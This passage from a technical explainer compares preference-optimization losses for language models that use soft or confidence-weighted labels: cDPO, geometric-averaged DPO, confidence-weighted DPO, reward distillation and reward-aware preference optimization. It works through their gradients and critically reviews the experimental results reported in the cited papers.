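Setting ε = 1 − c is safe in the FA-DPO loss because its weight shrinks to zero as c approaches 0.5. The log-odds that the label is correct are then the policy's margin plus log(c/(1 − c)), which is 1.39 for a confidence of 0.8. For a confidence of 0.99999, this term is 11.5, so only a margin below −11.5 could outweigh it. Stated confidence has the opposite problem. If it is 90% for nearly every pair, the method reduces to using a single flip rate of 0.1. Both problems call for recalibrating the confidence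 first, or for using a loss that allows for errors in it, such as DPO-PRO, the worst-case method of Kim and colleagues.

If a judge always picks the response it considers more likely to be better, its confidence in that verdict is never below 0.5, so this confidence can weaken a label but not reverse it. Reversing a label requires a second source of evidence. Suppose a human rater who is right 80% of the time picks the first response, and a calibrated judge that has not seen the rater's choice gives that response a 0.1 probability of being better. If their errors are independent, the log-odds add up to 1.39 − 2.20 = −0.81, which corresponds to a probability of 0.31 that the first response is better. This probability already accounts for possible errors by both the rater and the judge, so the developer can use it as the soft label in cDPO without further smoothing or correction.

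## Weighting each pair by confidence: geometric-averaged DPO

cDPO gives a close call a low target. Geometric-averaged DPO (GDPO) gives it little influence instead. Furuta and colleagues introduced the method in 2024, in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*. In the DPO loss, they replace each response's probability with a weighted geometric average of both:

- first response: π(y₁|x)^p̂ · π(y₂|x)^(1−p̂)
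- second response: π(y₁|x)^(1−p̂) · π(y₂|x)^p̂

They do the same for the reference model. At p̂ = 1 the probabilities stay as they were, and at p̂ = 0.5 the two averages are equal. In the margin, the log-ratio of the first response now has the coefficient p̂ − (1 − p̂) = 2p̂ − 1, and that of the second has the same coefficient with a minus sign. The margin m therefore becomes (2p̂ − 1)m, and the loss is

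−log σ((2p̂ − 1)m).

The geometric averages need a normalizing constant to be probabilities. Furuta and colleagues omit it because it is hard to estimate, so the derivation is only a rough motivation. GDPO is DPO with β replaced by β(2p̂ − 1) for each pair.

The gradient weight of a pair is

(2p̂ − 1)(1 − σ((2p̂ − 1)m)).

At m = 0 this equals p̂ − 0.5, which is also the cDPO weight, so with the same β both methods start with the same gradient. They separate as the margins grow. These are the weights once the policy's preference probability σ(m) has reached 0.9:

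| p̂ | DPO | cDPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | −0.40 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.10 | −0.35 | 0.04 |
| 0.75 | 0.10 | −0.15 | 0.13 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

A tied pair has no effect under GDPO, whereas cDPO pulls its margin back to zero. For a pair with p̂ = 0.55, cDPO lowers the margin strongly, while GDPO keeps raising it slightly.

### Confidence changes the speed, not the end point

For any p̂ above 0.5, the GDPO loss keeps falling as the margin m grows, so it has no finite optimum. Confidence affects how quickly the margin grows but doesn't set a target for it.

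Over a long training run, GDPO can end up giving less confident pairs more weight than more confident ones. Because the multiplier is inside the sigmoid, the gradient for a pair with p̂ = 0.55 fades only when m is ten times as large as for a pair with a hard label. In the table above, the pair with p̂ = 0.75 already has a larger weight than the pair with p̂ = 0.95. At m = 5, pairs with p̂ of about 0.63 have the largest weight.

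Suppose each pair has its own parameter, and each training step raises its margin by a tenth of its weight. The margins then grow as follows:

| Steps | p̂ = 0.55 | p̂ = 0.75 | p̂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.4 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 21.8 | 11.0 | 6.9 |

After 100 steps, the margins increase with the judge's confidence, but after 10,000 steps the pair with the lowest confidence has the largest margin. A full reversal is unlikely in real policies because they share parameters between pairs and train for a limited time. Furuta and colleagues also found that the average reward gap grew more slowly with GDPO than with DPO. Still, a developer who trains for many passes over a small dataset has reason to check the margins of low-confidence pairs separately.

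The reversal also limits a theoretical result in the same work, which gives GDPO a tighter bound than DPO on how far the policy falls short of the best one. The proof assumes that GDPO's learned reward gap equals DPO's gap multiplied by 2p̂ − 1. This holds for the first few steps, when margins grow in proportion to the initial weights. Under this assumption, the pair with p̂ = 0.55 would have a margin of 0.7 after 10,000 steps in the example, but its actual margin is 21.8.

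### Why GDPO needs a larger β

Multiplying every margin by a number below 1 shrinks the gradients, including those from fairly reliable pairs, so Furuta and colleagues compensate with a larger β. In their tests on Plasma Plan, a dataset of everyday planning tasks, GDPO did best at β = 0.3 and DPO at β = 0.1.

With these settings, GDPO's β for a pair is 0.03 at p̂ = 0.55, 0.10 at p̂ = 0.67 and 0.27 at p̂ = 0.95. At the start of training, pairs with p̂ above 0.67 therefore have a larger gradient than under DPO, and pairs below it have a smaller one. Furuta and colleagues call this implicit filtering.

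The search covered β from 0.1 to 0.5, and DPO did best at 0.1, the lowest value tested, so smaller values might have worked better still. In *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025), DPO on Llama-3-8B reached its highest win rate, 64.5%, at β = 0.01, though its scores on general benchmarks suffered. Part of GDPO's advantage could therefore come from using too large a β for the DPO baseline.

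### The IPO and ROPO versions

Furuta and colleagues also apply geometric averaging to IPO and ROPO. The geometric IPO (GIPO) loss is the ordinary IPO loss multiplied by (2p̂ − 1)², so a pair with p̂ = 0.55 gets 1% of the weight of a hard-labeled pair, and a pair with p̂ = 0.95 gets 81%. Unlike conservative IPO, GIPO uses the same target for every pair.

However, this loss doesn't follow from the substitution that produced GDPO. Putting the geometric averages into IPO multiplies the log-ratio gap by 2p̂ − 1 but leaves the constant 1/(2β) unchanged, so the target for the gap becomes 1/(2β(2p̂ − 1)). At p̂ = 0.55 that is ten times the target for a hard label, so the policy would be trained toward the largest gaps on the pairs the judge is least sure about. Furuta and colleagues' gradient formula also has this higher target, so it is unclear which version they ran. The printed loss is safer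 to implement.

Geometric ROPO (GROPO) uses the multiplied margin in both terms of the ROPO loss, so its optimum for p̂ above 0.5 is still infinite.

### The 2024 experiments

In the main experiments, Furuta and colleagues trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, with PaLM 2-L as the judge. They computed p̂ from the judge's probabilities for the tokens representing the two options, and averaged it over both orders of the options. They used three existing datasets: TL;DR, and the Helpful and Harmless parts of Anthropic's data.

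On the original pairs, most labels for TL;DR and Helpful were either below 0.55 or above 0.95. Averaging two near-certain verdicts, one for each order of the responses, would produce this pattern, because the average is close to 1 when the verdicts agree and close to 0.5 when they don't. For these datasets, the judge was prompted to give a rationale first, which tends to make verdict probabilities extreme. For Harmless, it was prompted only for an answer, and the labels were more spread out. Many of the apparent ties may therefore have been due to position bias.

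To get more moderate labels, Furuta and colleagues paired the original winning responses with new ones from PaLM 2-L. This gave about 93,000 training pairs for TL;DR, 44,000 for Helpful and 42,000 for Harmless. For Plasma Plan, they paired about 60,000 human-written plans with plans from PaLM 2-L. They also made two smaller versions, called Skewed and Stairs. Skewed has no labels of 0.8 or above, while Stairs covers labels from 0.65 to 0.9 and has more pairs at the lower end.

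The table shows how often PaLM 2-L, as the judge, preferred the policy's response over a reference response that PaLM 2-L itself had written. SFT is the supervised starting model, and cIPO is conservative IPO.

| Dataset | SFT | DPO | cDPO | GDPO | IPO | cIPO | GIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 16.2 | 16.9 | 17.2 | 19.3 | 20.4 | 19.7 | 21.9 |
| Helpful | 62.6 | 86.2 | 83.3 | 88.9 | 91.1 | 90.2 | 92.6 |
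| Harmless | 62.8 | 75.4 | 75.0 | 77.7 | 80.4 | 81.9 | 87.2 |
| Plasma Plan | 47.7 | 83.2 | 76.0 | 85.5 | 56.2 | 55.2 | 58.7 |
| Skewed | 47.7 | 84.8 | 68.6 | 86.9 | 47.6 | 52.4 | 54.1 |
| Stairs | 47.7 | 82.8 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 58.4 | 56.1 | 61.0 |

GDPO beat DPO on all six datasets, by 1.5 to 2.7 points. The choice of loss mattered more than the soft labels. IPO with hard labels beat GDPO on the first three datasets and lost to it by at least 25 points on the other three.

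Furuta and colleagues report larger gains where moderate labels are common, but their averages include comparisons with the conservative methods, and one of these, cDPO, did badly on Plasma Plan. When GDPO is compared only with DPO, its lead against reference responses from PaLM 2-L was no larger on the three Plasma Plan datasets than on the others. Against responses from GPT-4, the lead was larger on Plasma Plan, where GDPO won 72.4% of comparisons and DPO 66.2%. On the original pairs, GDPO led DPO by 1.4 to 1.8 points against PaLM 2-L but was slightly behind on TL;DR against GPT-4, with 6.4% to DPO's 6.7%.

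The ranking on Plasma Plan was the same with Google's open-weight Gemma models. With the 7-billion-parameter model, GDPO won 82.6% of comparisons, DPO 79.6% and cDPO 74.3%. With 30% of the labels randomly flipped for PaLM 2-XS, GDPO's win rate fell from 85.5% to 81.1% and DPO's from 83.2% to 79.6%. GDPO stayed ahead, but its win rate fell slightly more than DPO's, so this result only weakly supports the view that GDPO mitigates label noise.

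### One judge for everything

PaLM 2-L labeled the training pairs, wrote one response in each new pair and scored the final results. Furuta and colleagues also used its ratings to choose the best of the last four usable checkpoints from each run. The results therefore measure how well each method fits PaLM 2-L's preferences. Soft labels contain more information about those preferences than hard labels, so GDPO could score higher on this measure without producing text that people prefer.

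The judge agreed with human labels on 81.3% of 861 pairs of plans. That is good agreement, but GDPO beat DPO on Plasma Plan by only 20 prompts, about an eighth of the 161 pairs on which the judge and the human labels disagreed. The advantage also depends on counting wins. GDPO scored 64.8% and DPO 63.9% when measured by the judge's average probability that the policy's response was better. Furuta and colleagues report that the improvements are statistically significant, but they ran one seed per setting, so the test doesn't measure variation between training runs.

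Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the loss separately on image generation in *Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models*. They used labels from PickScore, a reward model for images, and rescaled its scores so that the highest and lowest in the dataset differed by 1, so p̂ could never exceed 0.73. To compensate, they multiplied 2p̂ − 1 by 10, for the same reason that GDPO needs a larger β. The full method, which also improved how training estimates the image-generation process, raised the median PickScore of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 21.29 with ordinary DPO to 22.08. Geometric averaging accounted for 0.21 of the 0.79-point gain. On another reward model, HPSv2.1, it accounted for 0.30 of a 4.20-point gain.

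Lu and colleagues also trained one version of the same model on each of five evaluators' labels, then scored every version with all five evaluators. Three of the five gave their highest score to the version trained on their own labels. A gain measured by the evaluator that supplied the labels is therefore likely to be somewhat inflated, although scores from the other evaluators also rose in this study.

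Evidence on soft labels in general is also mixed. *ADPO* (2025) compared soft and hard labels in 12 synthetic scenarios, with ten seeds for each. Hard labels did better in seven, including most of those with heavy or adversarial noise. Soft labels did better in the other five, including two of the three in which the test data differed from the training data.

### Better at classifying, worse at writing

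On Plasma Plan, Furuta and colleagues also tested how well each policy's margins predicted the judge's verdicts. DPO's margins matched the verdict on 94.0% of test pairs like those in training, but on only 61.6% of pairs that included a GPT-4 plan and 66.3% of those with a GPT-3.5 plan. GDPO lost less accuracy than DPO on the pairs with GPT plans. cDPO was the most accurate on average but produced the worst plans of the three.

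They attribute this to a mismatch between modeling preferences and generating text. cDPO fits the judge's probabilities, but greedy decoding, which they used in all the tests, picks the most likely token at each step. If the most likely text has a low reward, an accurate model of preferences can still write badly.

They illustrate this with an artificial problem with 100 possible actions and a reward that changes linearly from the first action to the last. The 500,000 training examples cluster around actions 20 and 70. They learn a reward function with each loss, then compute the policy as the data distribution times the exponential of the learned reward. The most likely action under cDPO is in the low-reward cluster, while DPO and GDPO move the policy toward higher rewards.

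But the cDPO policy here is close to optimal for the problem as stated, because RLHF's optimal policy depends on the reference model as well as the reward. Suppose the reference model makes a bad response three times as likely as a good one, but the good one's reward is 1 point higher. At β = 1, the optimal policy still slightly favors the bad response, by 3 to e, or about 1.1 to 1. At β = 0.5, it favors the good one by about 2.5 to 1. With accurate rewards and a lower β, greedy decoding would choose the good response. DPO and GDPO reach the high-reward region because they exaggerate the reward gaps, which has a similar effect to lowering β. DPO presumably used thresholded labels in this example, since 500,000 labels sampled from the true probabilities would have given it nearly the same rewards as cDPO.

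The language-model results may have the same cause. A policy that moved in the right direction but not far enough would classify well, because classification depends only on the sign of the margin, but it would still write much like the starting model. Furuta and colleagues found that cDPO changed the responses' probabilities less than DPO did. Across the three Plasma Plan datasets, cDPO's win rate against PaLM 2-L was lowest on Skewed, which lacked the highest labels and therefore the highest targets. Against GPT-4, however, cDPO did better on Skewed than on the full dataset (44.6% against 35.7%), which is hard to reconcile with either explanation.

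Conservative IPO's results are another reason to doubt that fitting p̂ is harmful in itself. Its target also depends on confidence, but it scored at most 2.3 points below IPO and beat it on two of the six datasets. The Plasma Plan results are weak evidence, because IPO itself barely improved on the starting model there. When Furuta and colleagues trained on Helpful and Harmless together, cDPO also had higher win rates than DPO, at 72.7% versus 71.6% on Helpful and 72.4% versus 70.3% on Harmless.

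Sampling from the policies instead of decoding greedily, and tuning β for cDPO, would separate the explanations. Furuta and colleagues searched over β only for DPO and GDPO. For cDPO on Plasma Plan they used β = 0.1, which gives a label of 0.8 a target log-ratio gap of 13.9. At β = 0.03 the target would be 46.

Length may matter too. In the two published sets of sample plans for these methods, cDPO's plans had three and six steps, DPO's had six and eight, and GDPO's had seven and eleven. The judge was told to look for complete and informative plans, and longer plans are more likely to seem that way. Two examples are weak evidence, but a comparison that controlled for length would be easy to run.

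### Putting the weight outside the sigmoid

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, use the same multiplier but apply it to the whole loss:

−(2p̂ − 1) log σ(m).

They call the DPO version CW-DPO, for confidence-weighted. Its gradient weight is (2p̂ − 1)(1 − σ(m)), so at any given margin a less confident pair has less influence. The optimal margin is still infinite, but the order of the pairs doesn't reverse. In the earlier example, the pair with p̂ = 0.55 would have a margin of 4.6 after 10,000 steps instead of 21.8, which is below the 6.9 of a pair with a hard label.

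Afzali and colleagues trained two tiny judges, OPT-125M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, as reward models on 30% of the human labels. The judges then labeled the remaining pairs to train larger models from the same families, but agreed with people on only 63% to 69% of those pairs. The table shows how often a separate reward model scored the trained policy's response above its starting model's. The middle column uses only the 30% of pairs with the largest score gaps.

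| Policy | Data | All pairs, equal weight | Top 30% | CW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | Harmless | 67.4 | 72.3 | 72.9 |
| OPT-1.3B | Helpful | 66.8 | 70.1 | 72.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | Both | 65.9 | 67.7 | 69.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmless | 66.9 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Helpful | 52.3 | 58.7 | 70.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Both | 63.2 | 71.3 | 75.2 |

These gains are larger than GDPO's, and the reward model that scored the results had not labeled the data. But each figure comes from a single run, and the baseline scores vary between tables. OPT-1.3B trained on human labels from both parts of the data scores 64.4 in one table and 71.5 in another, and Qwen2.5-7B scores 61.8 and 71.1. Afzali and colleagues don't explain these differences, which are larger than many of the gains. Their headline result is that CW-DPO with 20% of the human labels beats DPO with all of them, by 70.3 to 69.7.

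The form of the weight also mattered. On the Qwen models, weighting by 2p̂ − 1 averaged 72.7, while weighting by p̂, which counts a tied pair half as much as a certain one, averaged 69.4. Weighting by the raw score gap, capped at 1, averaged 68.4.

Other weighted losses don't drop ties completely. *GFRIEND* (2025) multiplies the DPO loss by log(1 + e^(αd)), where d is the difference in preference level between the two responses and α sets how sensitive the weight is to d. At d = 0 the weight is 0.69. The weight grows without limit as d increases, so a few pairs with extreme scores could dominate a batch.

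*Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) applies both a weight and a target to optimization problems instead of text. One version of its loss weights each ordered pair by the reward gap, which changes only the size of the gradient. A second version adds confidence regularization and has a finite optimal margin that rises with the reward gap. A developer who wants training to stop at smaller margins for closely matched pairs needs the second kind of loss.

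### Dropping the uncertain pairs

Filtering is weighting with a weight of 0 below some confidence threshold and 1 above it. It needs no change to the loss and saves the computation of training on the dropped pairs. Afzali and colleagues found that keeping the 30% of pairs with the highest confidence beat training on every pair in all six comparisons, although weighting did better still. The best threshold varied with the dataset. With judges that are wrong on about a third of pairs, much of the benefit probably comes from removing mislabeled pairs.

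In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided UltraFeedback's pairs into three groups by the gap between the two responses' ratings. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each group, and win rates on AlpacaEval 2 fell as the gaps became smaller. Because the groups were the same size, this shows that a close pair is worth less to DPO than a pair with a wider gap. Close pairs are also common, with about half of the dataset's pairs differing by less than one point.

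Pang and colleagues argue against discarding pairs of similar responses. DPO can lower the probability of both responses in such a pair, but the better one may still be a good example to imitate. Their method, MixDPO, uses DPO on the clearer pairs, then supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses from the 7,387 pairs with a gap below 0.5. In their tests, this worked better than leaving those pairs out. By contrast, a tied pair contributes nothing to GDPO's training, even when both responses are excellent.

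*Margin Adaptive DPO* weights pairs in the opposite direction from GDPO. It amplifies the loss on pairs with a small reward gap, which it treats as informative, and reduces it on pairs with a large gap to prevent overconfidence. If the reward model strongly contradicts the recorded label, the pair keeps its ordinary DPO loss, because amplifying a probable mistake could make training unstable. This makes sense if the labels on close pairs are reliable, for example because experts checked them. If the same uncertain judge supplied both the gap and the label, the method gives extra weight to the labels most likely to be wrong.

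DPO-PRO, the worst-case method of Kim and colleagues, pulls the policy toward the reference model on close pairs. Unless p̂ is close to 0 or 1, its loss equals the cDPO loss plus √(ρ p̂(1 − p̂)) times the size of the margin. With ρ = 0.1, the penalty on a tied pair is 0.16 per unit of margin in either direction, on top of cDPO's own pull toward zero. If training on other pairs has given the policy a strong preference between two responses that the judge rates as equal, DPO-PRO reduces that preference, while GDPO leaves it unchanged.

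## Matching a reward model's score gaps: reward distillation

A policy can learn from a reward model's score gap directly, without anyone converting the gap into a probability. Reward distillation trains the policy's implicit margin m to equal the gap. If the reward model scores the two responses s₁ and s₂, the loss is

(s₁ − s₂ − m)².

Three groups proposed versions of this loss in the first half of 2024: Mao, Li and colleagues, in *Don't Forget Your Reward Values*; Gao, Chang and colleagues, in *REBEL*; and Fisch and colleagues. The name "reward distillation" comes from knowledge distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs.

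Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of both the gap and the margin, so the loss stays the same and the pairs don't need a labeled winner. The reward model scores each response once, before training starts. Training then needs only the policy and the reference model, as in DPO, so the reward model can be much larger than the policy. Extra responses also require little additional scoring, since eight responses to one prompt need only eight scores and yield 28 pairs.

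cDPO with the label p̂ = σ(s₁ − s₂) has the same optimum, but the two losses differ in how hard they push a pair that hasn't reached it. The squared loss pushes in proportion to the remaining distance, as IPO does, while the cDPO weight almost vanishes once the judge's and the policy's probabilities are both close to 1. Leaving out the squared loss's constant factor of 2, the weights are:

| Score gap | Current margin | Squared loss | cDPO |
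|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 0.02 |

Pairs with large gaps therefore dominate training under the squared loss. For the pair with a gap of 8 and a margin of 4, the policy's preference probability is already 0.98 and the reward model's is 0.9997. These probabilities are nearly equal, yet this pair has eight times the weight of the pair with a gap of 0.5.

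IPO is the special case in which the target score gap between winner and loser is the same for every pair. These equal targets can conflict. If A beats B and B beats C, IPO's target of 0.5 for each pair puts A ahead of C by 1. Adding a comparison in which A beats C should support A's lead, but its target is also 0.5, so the best fit to all three targets shrinks that lead to 0.67. Fisch and colleagues prove that this compression happens in longer chains too. Score gaps from one reward model avoid the problem because the gap between A and C always equals the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. For the same reason, they can't represent preferences that run in a cycle.

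### When the minimizer solves the original problem

Fisch and colleagues prove that the policy with the lowest distillation loss also solves the RLHF problem from which DPO starts. The exact solution of that problem has a margin equal to the score gap on every possible pair, so its distillation loss is zero, the minimum. Any policy with zero loss must have the same probability ratios as this solution on every pair that the data can contain. If the data can contain every pair of responses, the policy must be the exact solution, because all the ratios match and probabilities sum to one.

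The theorem holds for any finite, deterministic reward, without assuming the Bradley-Terry model. It requires the reference model to give every response some probability, and it takes the minimum over all possible policies, which a real network only approximates. The hardest condition to meet is that every pair of responses to every prompt must have some chance of appearing in the data.

The argument needs only enough comparisons to link all the responses to a prompt in chains, because score gaps add up. For example, the gaps between A and B and between B and C determine the gap between A and C. Even linking all the responses is infeasible, though. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^940 possible responses of 200 tokens, and a typical preference dataset has two per prompt.

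With one pair per prompt, the loss constrains only the gap between the two responses' log-ratios. With β = 0.1 and a score gap of 1, the target log-ratio gap is 10. A policy can reach this target by making the better response 148 times more likely than under the reference model and the worse one 148 times less likely. It can also make the better response 148 times less likely and the worse one 3.3 million times less likely, with the lost probability going to text that the reward model never scored. Both policies have zero loss, so the probability of all other text depends on how the network generalizes.

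Gao and colleagues give a bound on what poor coverage can cost. They define a coefficient C as the largest factor by which a target policy's probability for any response exceeds that of the distribution that supplied the data. Up to constants, the learned policy's expected reward falls short of the target policy's by at most

√(1/T) + √(Cε),

where T is the number of training rounds and ε is the average squared error on the training pairs. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds between two responses whose scores differ by one point by about 22,000. If C is that large, an average squared error of only 0.0001 still allows a shortfall of about 1.5 points. This is a worst case, but it shows why a low training loss is weak evidence of a good policy. The bound also assumes that one response in each pair comes from the current policy, and data that come entirely from elsewhere add a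 further factor.

### Score gaps against verdicts

REBEL, the method of Gao and colleagues, applies the squared loss in rounds. In each round, the policy generates new pairs, the reward model scores them, and the policy fits the score gaps. The policy from the start of the round replaces the reference model. A single round on a fixed dataset is ordinary reward distillation.

Gao and colleagues compared one such round with DPO on the same data. Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and both methods trained on the responses that the reward model ArmoRM scored highest and lowest. Arena-Hard is a benchmark of difficult user requests, and the length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's preference for longer answers.

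| Policy | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.9 | 22.6 | 22.3 |
| DPO | 44.9 | 41.6 | 34.0 |
| REBEL, one round | 48.3 | 41.8 | 34.5 |
| REBEL, two rounds | 50.0 | 48.5 | 30.4 |

REBEL's advantage after one round is credited to the score gaps, but only the length-controlled figure differs by more than half a point. Pairing the best response with the worst also leaves few pairs with similar scores, so the gaps could add little to the verdicts.

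Score gaps had a clearer advantage in an online test on TL;DR. The baseline, an iterative DPO, also generated new pairs as it trained, but used only which response scored higher. With a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, REBEL's summaries beat human-written ones 55.1% of the time, compared with 47.2% for the baseline. With 2.8 billion parameters, the figures were 70.2% and 63.1%. These are averages over three seeds, with standard deviations of about 1.4 points. The advantage will probably be smaller offline, because a fixed dataset covers the policy's current behavior much less well than freshly generated pairs do.

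Mao and colleagues trained offline with value-based calibration, which uses the squared loss but divides each score gap by the spread of scores on that prompt. A 2.8-billion-parameter model generated 8 or 16 responses per prompt, and the DPO baseline trained on rankings from the same reward model. GPT-4 preferred the new method's response more often than DPO's, by 6.5 percentage points on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and by 20.9 points on TL;DR. Two doctoral students, who didn't know which method had written each response, preferred the new method 37.5% to 30.5% on Anthropic's data and 45.5% to 28.5% on TL;DR. The difference on Anthropic's data could easily be chance in a sample of 100 prompts.

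Mao and colleagues attribute the larger gain on TL;DR to a better reward model, which agreed with human labels on 73.3% of pairs in TL;DR and 67.8% in Anthropic's data. This is plausible, because a target that includes the size of the gap exposes training to more of the reward model's errors, but two datasets can't establish it. Their final loss also gives extra weight to badly fitted pairs, which may account for some of the gain.

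### Reward-aware preference optimization

NVIDIA used a logarithmic version of the idea to train Nemotron-4 340B, an open-weight language model. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), some rejected responses were only slightly worse than the chosen ones and others were far worse. DPO's objective was to widen the margin as much as possible in both cases, so the policy unlearned good responses that had narrowly lost.

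Reward-aware preference optimization (RPO) uses the score gap to prevent this. Its loss is the KL divergence between the reward model's preference probability and the policy's:

p̂ log(p̂/σ(m)) + (1 − p̂) log((1 − p̂)/σ(−m)), where p̂ = σ(η(s₁ − s₂)).

The factor η sets the scale of the scores. Splitting the logarithms gives

[p̂ log p̂ + (1 − p̂) log(1 − p̂)] − p̂ log σ(m) − (1 − p̂) log σ(−m).

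The part in brackets doesn't depend on the policy, and the rest is the cDPO loss. RPO in this form therefore has the same gradient as cDPO with labels from a reward model. For p̂ = 0.8, the RPO loss at m = 0 is 0.19 and the cDPO loss is 0.69, and the difference is 0.50 at every margin. As the score gap grows without limit, the RPO loss becomes the ordinary DPO loss.

NVIDIA first trained the model with DPO on 160,000 pairs, then ran three rounds of RPO on a set of 300,000 pairs, with η = 1. Each round started from the previous round's model and also used it as the reference model.

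| Benchmark | After DPO | RPO, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| GSM8K (math) | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval (code) | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |

The scores rose, but they don't show that RPO is better than DPO, because RPO started from the DPO-trained model and used more pairs, with a looser quality filter. Repeated rounds also let the policy move further. If the policy fits the same score gaps exactly in every round, three rounds change the odds between two responses as much as one round with a third of the β. More DPO training might have brought similar gains.

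*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), also from NVIDIA, generalizes the loss to allow other measures of the distance between m and η(s₁ − s₂). The KL divergence gives cDPO and DPO. The squared distance gives reward distillation, and also IPO when the gap is constant.

### Choosing the scale of the scores

Reward scores have no natural unit. A judge that rates responses from 0 to 100 might score two of them 5 points apart, which at β = 0.1 gives a target log-ratio gap of 50. If the developer rescales the ratings to run from 0 to 10, the target falls to 5.

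Under the squared loss, raising η is equivalent to lowering β by the same factor, apart from a change in the scale of the loss. Sun and colleagues therefore fix η at 1 for this version and tune only β. In the KL version, η determines the probability assigned to a score gap, and β determines how far the policy must move to match that probability. A gap of 0.5 becomes a soft label of 0.62 at η = 1 and 0.993 at η = 10. If η is too small, nearly every label is close to 0.5, and if it is too large, the labels are effectively hard.

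When score gaps and margins are small, the distinction disappears because the KL loss is close to (η(s₁ − s₂) − m)²/8. For example, with η = 1, a score gap of 0.5 and a margin of 0, the KL loss is 0.030 and the approximation gives 0.031.

For a calibrated reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, η = 1 is the natural choice. NVIDIA's reward model instead predicts human ratings of five qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness, and combines them into a weighted sum, so its training doesn't tie a one-point score gap to a particular probability. For a model like this, a developer can fit η on human-labeled pairs, then tune β for the policy separately.

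Mao and colleagues remove the unit by dividing each gap by the standard deviation of the scores for that prompt's sampled responses. This is equivalent to using a stronger KL penalty on prompts where scores vary more. The division stops a few prompts with extreme scores from dominating the squared loss, but it also discards part of the reward model's confidence. For example, a gap of 0.1 on a prompt with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a gap of 2 on a prompt with a standard deviation of 2 both become 1. When the eight responses to a prompt are about equally good, the division enlarges differences that may be mostly noise.

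*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) replaces each score with its quantile, the share of the reference model's responses to the prompt that score no higher. These quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the constant Z(x) has a known value, and the policy can fit each response's own reward instead of a gap between two. At β = 0.1, the targets make responses above about the 77th percentile more likely and those below it less likely. Because a good response has its own target, a collapse in its probability raises the loss, which isn't guaranteed when the loss depends only on gaps.

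### The framework's ablations

Sun and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison of the losses. They treated NVIDIA's reward model as the true judge, using it both to label the training pairs and to score the results, so its score gaps were correct by definition. Supervised fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B generated responses to 120,000 prompts from real users, and each pair combined the highest-scoring response with a randomly chosen one.

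The table shows win rates against the starting model on held-out user prompts and on AlpacaEval prompts. The 8B figures are averages of three runs, and the 70B figures come from a single run.

| Loss | Responses per prompt | 8B, user prompts | 8B, AlpacaEval | 70B, user prompts | 70B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2 | 70.5 | 71.6 | 81.7 | 82.2 |
| RPO, KL | 2 | 69.1 | 72.8 | 78.7 | 80.9 |
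| RPO, KL | 4 | 70.2 | 72.3 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| RPO, squared | 2 | 63.3 | 62.8 | 72.1 | 73.7 |
| RPO, squared | 4 | 60.1 | 63.8 | 76.1 | 73.4 |
| RPO, KL, online | 4 | 78.6 | 77.9 | 85.7 | 85.5 |

Even with perfect score gaps, the KL version did no better than DPO overall. The evaluation may be part of the reason, because it measures only how highly the judge scores the responses, and exaggerating the gaps, as DPO does, can raise those scores. Sun and colleagues also kept the checkpoint with the best average score, which protects DPO from overfitting.

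The scale may matter too. The 8B model's average score rose by only about 0.2 points in training, which suggests that most gaps between its responses were a fraction of a point. Sun and colleagues searched values of η from 1 to 100. A value near the top of that range would turn most of these gaps into nearly hard labels, making the KL version almost the same as DPO.

The squared loss did 7 to 10 points worse than DPO when both used two responses per prompt. This conflicts with Gao and colleagues and with Mao and colleagues, who found that a squared loss matched or beat DPO. The studies used different reward models, pairs and evaluations, so it isn't clear which difference matters. One cause may be the heavy weight that the squared loss puts on large gaps, which Mao and colleagues would have reduced by dividing by the standard deviation. The squared loss was also less stable in the online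 runs, and several of them crashed.

Going from two to four responses per prompt made no consistent difference, but generating responses during training raised the KL version's win rate by 4.5 to 8.6 points. This fits the analysis of coverage, because responses generated during training are samples of what the policy has become likely to write, and two more samples from the starting model add little information about that.

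The online gains depended on having the true judge. When Sun and colleagues replaced it with a reward model trained on the preference pairs, the online win rates fell to between 52% and 59%, well below offline DPO. The learned model's scores kept rising while the true judge's scores fell. They didn't test offline distillation from the learned reward model, which is what a developer with only labeled pairs would need to do.

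### Using several reward models

A policy that fits one reward model also fits its mistakes. Fisch and colleagues therefore propose a pessimistic version that uses several plausible reward models. For each reward model, they take the policy's expected reward minus the reference model's. They then look for the policy that maximizes the smallest of these differences, after subtracting the usual β times the KL divergence.

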